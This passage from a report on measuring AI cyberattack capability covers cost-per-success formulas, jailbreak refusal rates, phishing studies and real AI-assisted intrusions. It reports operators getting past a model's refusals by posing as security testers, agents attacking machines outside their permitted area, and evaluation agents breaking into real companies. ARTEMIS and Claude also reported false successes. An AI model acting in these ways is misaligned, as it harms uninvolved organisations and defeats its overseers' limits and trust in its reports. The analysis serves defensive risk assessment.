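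### Larger budgets

AISI and Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts under the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which most criminals could afford.

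Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens, and the five after that another 100 million.

AISI's April result for The Last Ones, in which Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, fits this pattern. Later results are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score below the maximum. More tokens would probably not have made many of its failed attempts succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, apparently because the attack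 was too difficult for it.

Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 10 million tokens per attempt, every model would have scored zero, however many attempts it made. AISI also estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance of completing a 14-hour task.

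The test software gave the models an advantage by reporting whether they had completed the task. A real attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but may not know whether the stolen database is the valuable one.

### Repeated tries and cost per success

If an attacker has the same chance p of succeeding on every try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

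P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The agent that took over the copy of Brandt Tiles in three attempts out of ten would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7^5). Even an agent that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 63% chance in 100 attempts.

An attacker who keeps trying until something works also needs to know what that will cost. If each try costs c, the average is:

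Expected cost per success = c / p

For example, if each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. About a third of attackers would still have no success after spending $500.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report the cost per success alongside the success rate. On one Irregular challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs. But each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. Irregular says testers typically make between a few dozen and a hundred runs, so a rate this low is probably based on one or two successes, and the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

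On another challenge, which included moving between machines, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at a cost of $965 per success. The average run cost $40.18, but the successful ones cost only $7.15, because failed runs continued until they reached the limit. If Irregular had stopped every run at $10 and the same runs had succeeded, each success would have cost at most $240. A criminal could learn when to give up by practising on similar targets. AISI found that cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go into attempts that fail anyway.

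Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. If p is close to 1, a success costs about as much as a run. Thesis9 gives a median cost per run of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, but the formula requires the mean, which a few expensive runs could raise. Even at the lowest success rates compatible with these results, about 73% and 71%, the costs per success would be only about $230 and $600. If a real company's defences cut the success rate to 10% without changing the cost of a run, they would be $1,680 and $4,290.

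GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the formula gives no cost for it. Irregular treats a complete failure as a likely limit of the model's ability, but wants testers to report how much they spent before stopping. A small number of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since even twelve in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Prices like these also go out of date quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023, based on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. If hacking followed the same trend, the $168 attack would cost about $13 a year later.

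### When retrying does not help

The first formula assumes that each try is independent, but an agent that fails once may fail again for the same reason. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts across many companies because it has a 60% chance at half of them and no chance at the other half. With five tries at each company, it would succeed at about 49% of them, not the 83% the formula gives. If it always succeeded at three companies in ten and never at the other seven, its success rate would stay at 30% however often it retried.

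A benchmark average is a poor estimate of p because it mixes easy tasks with impossible ones. Repeated attempts on one target give a better one. The three successes in ten attempts at Brandt Tiles all came on the same copy of the network, so further attempts on that copy would probably help.

Retrying also works badly if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker can try to break a program on a private computer any number of times, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues allow their adversary only one try at targets of the second kind.

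Many real targets fall somewhere in between. Suppose each failed try has a chance d of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out for good. Each round ends in success with probability p, or in a lockout with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is then:

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 30% and d is 50%, an attacker with unlimited money succeeds only about 46% of the time. At Brandt Tiles, where the contractor comes in two days a week, d might be 5%, which would raise the attacker's success rate to about 90%.

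An attacker can also do much of the trial and error where defenders can't see it. If Brandt Tiles runs a common web application, a gang can install the same version on its own machine, let the agent fail there a hundred times and attack the company only once it has a working exploit. A gang that doesn't care which company it robs can also try a different one each time. Irregular considers cost per success most useful for assessing indiscriminate attacks like these. It is much less useful for assessing a spy who needs to get into one well-guarded network unnoticed.

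### Tests with and without safeguards

When a model refuses to help with an attack, a test normally records a failure, even if the model could have done the work. Testers who want to know what a model can do therefore use a version without its safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy. A test of the product as sold, with its safeguards on, understates what someone could do after getting around them.

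OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks (tricks for making a model ignore its rules), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance that at least one worked. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so failed tricks may make later ones less likely to work. A long attack also requires the model to comply with more than one request.

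Developers may also offer more than one version of a model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI lets approved security professionals use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, although OpenAI still monitors them. A test of the ordinary version would not show what someone could do with a stolen professional account.

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them privately, so the difference between model and product largely disappears. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or ban anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which safeguards were hardly an obstacle, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers asked again.

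AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear by mid-2027. Testing a closed model without safeguards would then give early warning of what anyone could soon run. However, AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

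AISI also says its setup probably understates these models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It ran each model separately, while an attacker could combine several. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could use GLM-5.2 until it got stuck and then switch to Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run but performed worse than either, and its low price wouldn't help with a necessary step it couldn't complete.

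A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than it would in real use.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

Larger budgets and repeated tries raise the estimate of an attacker's chances, while defenders lower it. Nobody knows whether the errors from leaving these out of a test roughly cancel, because nobody has measured both on the same network. AISI studied large budgets on ranges without active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared defended and undefended machines, but gave the attacker only an hour.

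The errors also change from one model to the next. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39% of the time on the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%, but Astra was hardly any better at evading detection. A reduction that correctly allows for defenders in GPT-5.6 Sol's scores might therefore be wrong for GPT-6 Astra's.

Each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance to get in and the defenders another chance to notice, so a single corrected figure could mislead even if both effects were measured well. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in on each attempt. At a company where nobody is watching, five independent attempts raise that chance to 83%. At another company, the security team halves the attacker's chance on the first attempt and always blocks later ones, so the chance is 15% however many attempts the attacker can pay for. The average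 of the two is 49%, which is badly wrong for both companies.

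## Tests on live networks and on real people

A working network contains things that the designer of a simulated network may overlook, such as an old server that modern browsers will not open. It also has users, who may click a link in a fraudulent email. Some researchers have therefore tested AI on a network in daily use, on volunteers and on the staff of whole organisations.

### A working university network

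In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's access rights. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and compared their results with those from the first ten hours of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS.

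In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands out tasks to other models, up to eight of them at once in this test, and a separate part checks their findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the tasks. Contestants earned points for each flaw according to how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do:

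Total score = sum over all flaws of (technical complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight ranged from 1 for a harmless piece of information to 8 for a critical flaw. The table shows six of the 15 contestants that found anything.

| Contestant | Reports | Valid reports | Total score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
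| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent (a simpler scaffold) with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

ARTEMIS's second place does not depend much on the scoring rule. The same version would have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity or on the number of valid reports. The price that Lin and colleagues highlight, $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, is more misleading because it is for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, it cost about $66 per valid finding, compared with $30 for the cheaper version and about $87 for the average professional.

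These costs don't include checking the reports. Two of the professionals' 71 reports were wrong, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. The contractor at Brandt Tiles might lose an hour to a false report like this, while a criminal would find that the password didn't work and try something else.

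ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS missed this because it had trouble with graphical pages. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals exploited. The server's page would not load in the professionals' browsers, but ARTEMIS reached it from the command line.

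Two results show how poorly an artificial test can predict performance on a live network. Incalmo, which had succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, found nothing on the university network because its rigid task plan made it stall during early reconnaissance. On Cybench's puzzles, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%), but on the university network it scored almost three times as many points in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues ran each agent only once on the network, so the exact ratio means little. But a short puzzle probably cannot measure how well a scaffold keeps track of thousands of machines for ten hours.

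Several conditions remained artificial. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. A member of the research team watched each agent and could shut it down. The contestants had access for four days, whereas a professional test usually lasts one or two weeks. They were also not allowed to send fraudulent emails, which are among the most common ways into a real company.

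The results are also out of date. Both versions of ARTEMIS used models from 2025, which are much less capable than the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range a year later. An agent with current models would probably do better on the same network, at least while the staff let it continue.

### What AI adds to a human attacker

ARTEMIS competed against people, but many attackers use AI as an assistant. To measure how much AI helps them (the uplift), researchers recruit people of similar skill, give them the same task, randomly choose who may use AI and compare the two groups' average results. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled or eager ones might choose AI, which would make it look more useful than it is.

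Some studies of AI assistance cannot measure uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one beginner who practised with an AI agent for almost a year and attempted the challenges of a hacking contest. It compares the beginner with the 29 people who had entered the contest the year before. Such a study can show in detail how someone learns, but not how well the same beginner would have done after a year without the AI.

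In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 40 people, matched into 20 pairs mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other had to work without any LLM. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a test network. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a person.

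| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings (average) | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Score (average) | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked machines outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The most worrying difference for a company is that 65% of the people with AI got into the internal network, compared with 15% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for this 50-percentage-point difference is about 20 to 70 points, ignoring the pairing. AI clearly helped, but the groups were too small to show whether it helped moderately or enormously.

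Uplift also depends on how hard the task is. If 19 of the 20 people without AI had reached the internal network, AI could have helped at most one more person reach it. The same AI might therefore provide a lot of uplift against a well-built network but almost none against a company whose server still has its default password. AI also did not help everyone equally. The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best person with AI scored 135.

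The agent working alone found more flaws than the average person using it, yet it never got beyond the outer part of the network, where it kept looking for flaws in one web application. One participant's agent got stuck on the same application until the participant told it to go back to another one, which led further into the network. Tests of AI without a person can therefore understate what an attacker and an agent can do together. A test that only counts flaws could also wrongly rank the agent alone above a person using it.

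The AI help cost about 5% of each participant's fee of 1,000 yuan, or roughly $7.50. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on machines outside the permitted area, compared with eight by those without it, although four people were responsible for most of these. In some cases the agent went on to a forbidden network without asking. A professional who does this may lose a client, but criminals don't work under such restrictions.

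The trial gave help to people who already knew something about penetration testing, so it does not show how much a complete beginner would gain. The gain for beginners matters for how many new attackers AI might create.

### Who clicks on AI-written emails

Researchers can test fraudulent emails on real people fairly safely, because the link can lead to a harmless page. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card. Participants gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the links recorded clicks.

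The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first received ordinary spam, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. Everyone in the second received the same invitation to join a research project, written by human experts. The third received personalized emails written by an AI tool that had searched the web for each person. The fourth received similar AI emails that the researchers could correct before sending.

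In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen later sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour and received one to three emails. One email offered free coffee at a charity event.

In the largest of these trials, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory security training. The employees did not give consent and could not opt out, but the university told them beforehand to expect a phishing exercise. An AI wrote personalised emails to employees who had information about them online, except for 100 emails that a researcher wrote by hand. Other employees received one of two generic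 messages.

| Trial | Recipients | Clicked on AI-written personal emails | Clicked on other emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people at or near universities | 54%, or 56% with human corrections | 12% on altered spam, 54% on the experts' email |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | None sent beyond the recipient's name in the published example | 11% clicked on at least one AI-written email |
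| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | 10.0% | 24.2% on handwritten personal emails, about 4% on generic ones |

The figures of 54% and 11% are a poor guide to how much more careful older people are than students, because the two groups got different emails. The AI had researched the people in the first trial and could offer them work in their own field, while the older volunteers got offers like the free coffee. Knowing about the study may also have made both groups more or less suspicious than usual. The figures also depend on what is counted, since 11% of the older volunteers clicked but only 4.5% of the emails succeeded.

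The warning at the German university probably lowered its click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received no warning clicked more often. They also cite Weinz and colleagues' study of three organisations, in which some AI-written emails drew clicks from more than 30% of recipients, particularly in smaller companies. That result may be the most relevant for Brandt Tiles, but its employees would have different habits, spam filters and reasons to trust a message.

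Comparisons within a trial are more reliable, because similar people received the different emails under the same conditions. In the trial with 101 people, personal AI emails clearly did better than altered spam, with 95% confidence intervals of about 35% to 71% for the fully automated emails and 4% to 29% for the spam.

The finding that AI matched human experts is weaker. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding and colleagues report that a formatting error changed the link in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who received the faulty version clicked, which must mean eight of the 11, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The error could have raised the experts' click rate and hidden a real advantage for the AI, but with groups this small, the difference could also be luck.

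The experts had also written one email for everybody, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. When a researcher at the German university spent seven minutes on each email, using the same information as the AI, 24.2% of recipients clicked, compared with 10.0% for the AI's emails. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets, and current models would presumably write better emails too.

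Czybik and colleagues say that personalised AI emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, but that comparison mixes different groups of people. Employees with no information about them online could receive only generic emails, and they clicked on these somewhat less often than employees with information online. Among the employees with information online, the two generic emails had click rates of about 7% and 5%, so personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Only around 300 of these employees received each generic email, so the true factor is uncertain.

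Collecting more information did not make the AI's emails more effective. About 12% of people with little or moderate information online clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the model tended to lose specific details when summarising a lot of text.

The university set its spam filter to let the trial's emails through. This probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it separately.

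### From a click to stolen money

Someone who clicks a phishing link has usually not lost anything yet. The attacker may still need the person to type a password into a fake login page, and then has to use the password before anyone changes it. To steal money, the attacker must also find an account worth stealing from and get a payment past the bank's checks.

The 12 older volunteers whom Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" had only clicked through to a page that explained the study. One of them, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently fallen for a real scam message, but his bank declined the payment.

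A few experiments also record what people do after clicking a phishing link. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to about 9,000 employees of an American university and recorded separately who clicked and who entered login details. The emails imitated internal university messages, such as one from a supervisor whose account an attacker had taken over. They found that AI-written emails worked about as well as those written by communications professionals.

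Research by Oest and colleagues measured the step from a click to a loss on real phishing websites, before LLMs were widespread. At least 7.42% of visitors to those sites gave away their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Suppose 10% of the 120 people at Brandt Tiles click on an email, as at the German university, and 7.42% of those then give away a password. That makes 12 clicks and about one stolen password. If the employees act independently, there is about a 59% chance that the attacker gets at least one. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines rates from different populations, but it shows why a low click rate may not protect a company when one password is enough to get in.

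Heiding and colleagues tried to turn clicks into money with a simple formula:

Expected income per email = m × p × q

Here m is the income from a successful fraud, p is the chance of a click and q is the chance that a click leads to payment. They measured p and took $136 for m from an industry estimate. They found no credible estimate of q for crime, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, from 0.6% to 7.9%. At a click rate of 54%, an AI-written email is worth between $0.44 and $5.78. They calculate that a phisher with American living costs would earn less than in an ordinary job at the lowest value of q and over $300 an hour at the highest, and the click rate doesn't show which value is closer to the truth.

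A higher response rate can even be bad for the attacker. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why some fraudsters tell absurd stories about princes and lost fortunes. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but the fraudster has to correspond with everyone who replies, and most of them will become suspicious before they pay. A story that "repels all but the most gullible" saves the fraudster from wasting time on the rest.

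The argument can be put as a simple condition. If d is the share of people replying who eventually pay, G is the average payment and c is the cost of dealing with one reply, the fraud makes a profit only if:

d × G > c

Suppose each reply to a fraudulent email costs the fraudster $20 in work, and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible email brings 10,000 replies and 50 payments, so the fraudster earns $100,000 but spends $200,000. An absurd email brings only 200 replies but 30 payments, so the fraudster earns $60,000 and spends $4,000. Only the absurd email is profitable, even though its response rate is 50 times lower.

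The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley's argument is circular, like saying that a worm catches the fish that bite worms. This objection overlooks the cost of replies that lead to nothing. The absurd story is profitable because it reduces the number of such replies. However, Herley's argument is about what would be profitable and does not prove that fraudsters choose their stories for this reason.

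AI could remove the reason for absurd stories. Heiding and Lermen point out that LLMs can hold long conversations with many victims and gain their trust. If a model handled each reply in the example for 10 cents, the plausible email would make a profit of $99,000 and the absurd one just under $60,000. The plausible email would also be more profitable in fraud that needs no conversation, such as a false login page that collects passwords automatically. A click or reply rate is therefore a better guide to severity when each response costs little to handle, though it still doesn't measure what the victims lose.

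### What researchers cannot test with permission

Larger samples would solve some of these problems. Lin and colleagues could have run each agent several times, and Heiding and colleagues could have recruited a thousand people instead of a hundred. But the trial with 7,741 employees took place at one university, so its large sample makes the click rates precise only for that university. A precise click rate for small wholesalers would require a trial at many of them.

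Organisations that agree to a test may also be unusual. The university that hosted ARTEMIS had an IT department, monthly scans for flaws and a policy for reporting them. Many companies as small as Brandt Tiles have none of these. The companies most at risk may be the least likely to invite researchers in, because nobody there has time to fix what the test would find.

The law and research ethics prevent researchers from testing all the stages of an attack together. Lin and colleagues had to rule out fraudulent emails, while the phishing experiments ended at a click or a login page. No trial described here let an AI trick an employee, use the stolen password to enter the network and continue to the valuable data. Multiplying the success rates of separate experiments gives a poor estimate of how often a whole attack would succeed, because the employee whose password is easiest to steal may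 have access to nothing important or may be an administrator with broad access.

A test may also exclude attacks through systems that belong to someone else. Lin and colleagues forbade attacks on the university's suppliers and cloud providers, which had not agreed to take part. At Brandt Tiles, the contractor's own laptop might be the easiest way into the order database, but a tester would need the contractor's permission to attack the laptop.

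Penetration testers also have different aims from criminals. ARTEMIS earned points for every flaw and often moved on immediately after reporting one, whereas a criminal who has one good way in doesn't need another. Criminals can wait months for a better moment, but they also have to worry about arrest and how to turn stolen data into money. Researchers can pay a volunteer to imitate the break-in, but not to decide whether attacking Brandt Tiles is worth the risk, or to delete its backups before demanding a ransom.

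## What records of actual attacks show

Unlike tests, records of actual attacks cover the criminals' decisions and the victims' losses, but whoever writes a record usually sees only part of the attack. AI companies can read what attackers typed into their models, though they may never learn how much money a victim lost. The owner of Brandt Tiles would know the exact loss, but probably not whether the thief had used AI.

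### A spying campaign run largely by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group of users was breaking into organisations with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven.

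The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but the share depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time in these two examples. None of these figures include the work of building the framework.

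The share of the work that Claude did also doesn't measure how much of the harm it caused. A well-funded state group could have hired people to do the same work, so some of the intrusions might have happened anyway. Claude's main contribution may have been to let a few operators attack many organisations at once.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. ARTEMIS made a similar error on the university network when it reported a failed login as successful. A benchmark that automatically checks for a hidden string does not measure the time spent checking false claims, because a false claim only earns no points.

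Other security specialists doubted the account. The Stack collected several of their objections, including one from djnn, who complained that Anthropic had published none of the usual traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He was not a neutral critic either, because Meta released open models. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticised the lack of such traces, while Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

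There is now less reason for Tentler's doubt, since AISI has watched newer models take over whole simulated networks by themselves. But that does not prove what an older model did in 2025, and the complaint about evidence still holds because no outsider can check how many intrusions succeeded or how much of the work Claude did. File fingerprints would have been of limited use because the group relied mostly on common open-source tools, but its server addresses might have helped other companies find out whether they had been targets.

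### The cases that AI companies choose to publish

Anthropic has since published more detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for several groups. Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods in July. Four of Anthropic's cases show what attackers obtained with Claude's help.

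| Attacker | Some of the results |
|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | More than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency, out of about 50 targets |
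| One French-speaking political activist | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

These losses are more concrete than a test score, and some of them reached companies that nobody had attacked directly. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If Brandt Tiles kept its customer list with such a provider, it could lose the list in the same way, even if the contractor looked after the company's own servers carefully.

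The activist also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. A company that expects to restore last night's backup and lose only a morning may therefore be too optimistic.

The Russian-speaking group's AI agents checked whether antivirus products detected its malware, and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. Most cyber ranges give an agent no reason to do this. GPT-6 Astra's mediocre score on Irregular's evasion tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attacker could evade detection if they can keep revising a tool before using it again.

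But Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable ones, so their average harm is probably higher than that of a typical case. There is also no comparison group to show how much AI added. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for ways into networks before AI. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The records therefore involve less capable models than the best test results do, and may understate what attackers will do once they have models like Fable and Mythos.

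*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Real attackers thus seldom used Claude for the stage that cyber ranges are built to test. They may have needed little help with that stage, or they may rarely have reached it.

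The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The rating adds up separate scores for the attacker, the AI's contribution and the possible impact rather than estimating damage, so someone who writes working malware but never uses it can still get a high score. The 832 accounts include only those for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the attacker's methods.

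### What other companies have seen

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step on a widely used administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began, in which case it did no harm.

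Google inferred from the code that the criminals had used a model, but did not see them use it. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The malicious program LONGSTREAM contains a similar clue, checking 32 times whether the computer is set to daylight saving time. Google thinks an AI wrote these pointless checks to make the program look harmless. Such clues can be convincing, but an attacker could remove them or ask the model for plainer code.

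The same Google report says that attackers most often use AI as other people do, for research and solving technical problems. By September, Google was reporting that criminals and states increasingly used AI to automate and scale up their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing move from simple prompts to autonomous teams of agents. This fits the rise in AI-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC announced the same month.

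OpenAI's published cases have been less dramatic. The Stack notes that in October 2025 OpenAI described attackers using its models to build basic malware of low to middling quality. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* gave evidence of misuse but not of break-ins. It described two propaganda campaigns that used invented journalists and a fake think tank.

Criminals' online discussions provide evidence that does not depend on one AI company's customers. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), the security firm Sophos read four criminal forums and found considerable scepticism about AI. A follow-up in early 2025 found somewhat more interest but still no wholesale adoption. These studies are now old, and the most capable criminals may not discuss their methods on forums. Still, the studies suggest that many criminals waited to see whether the tools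 were useful, which is consistent with slow adoption.

### Agents that reached real companies during tests

The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's ExploitGym runs affected real victims, though no criminal carried it out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging system. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Dubach (2026) adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over five days and that the agents reached five customer datasets.

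OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations. There were three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude took login details from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
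- In another run, harmful code that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- In the last run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the success rate of an AI attack, because in nearly all the other runs Claude was presumably working on the simulated targets it had been given. Similarly, one company out of 9,000 doesn't mean that the other 8,999 were secure, because scanning a system is much less than attacking it and the model stopped early.

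The targets were real, and nobody had prepared them for a test. Claude needed only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the third incident, it read login details from an exposed debugging page, much like the forgotten page on the Brandt Tiles website. These incidents are direct evidence that the simple weaknesses in many simulated networks also exist in real ones, and that an agent can find them without being told where to look.

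The incidents also provide a little evidence about detection. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed anything. Three victims are too few to give a detection rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one detection in three runs from about 1% to 91%. The two unnoticed break-ins would probably have remained unknown if Anthropic had not reviewed its own records and told the victims, which an ordinary criminal would have been unlikely to do.

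Unlike criminals, the agents also had no reason to encrypt files or demand money, because they were working to complete a task. A thief with the same access might have done much more damage. On the other hand, the models ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible also used an exceptionally large amount of computing, which a small gang might not be able to afford.

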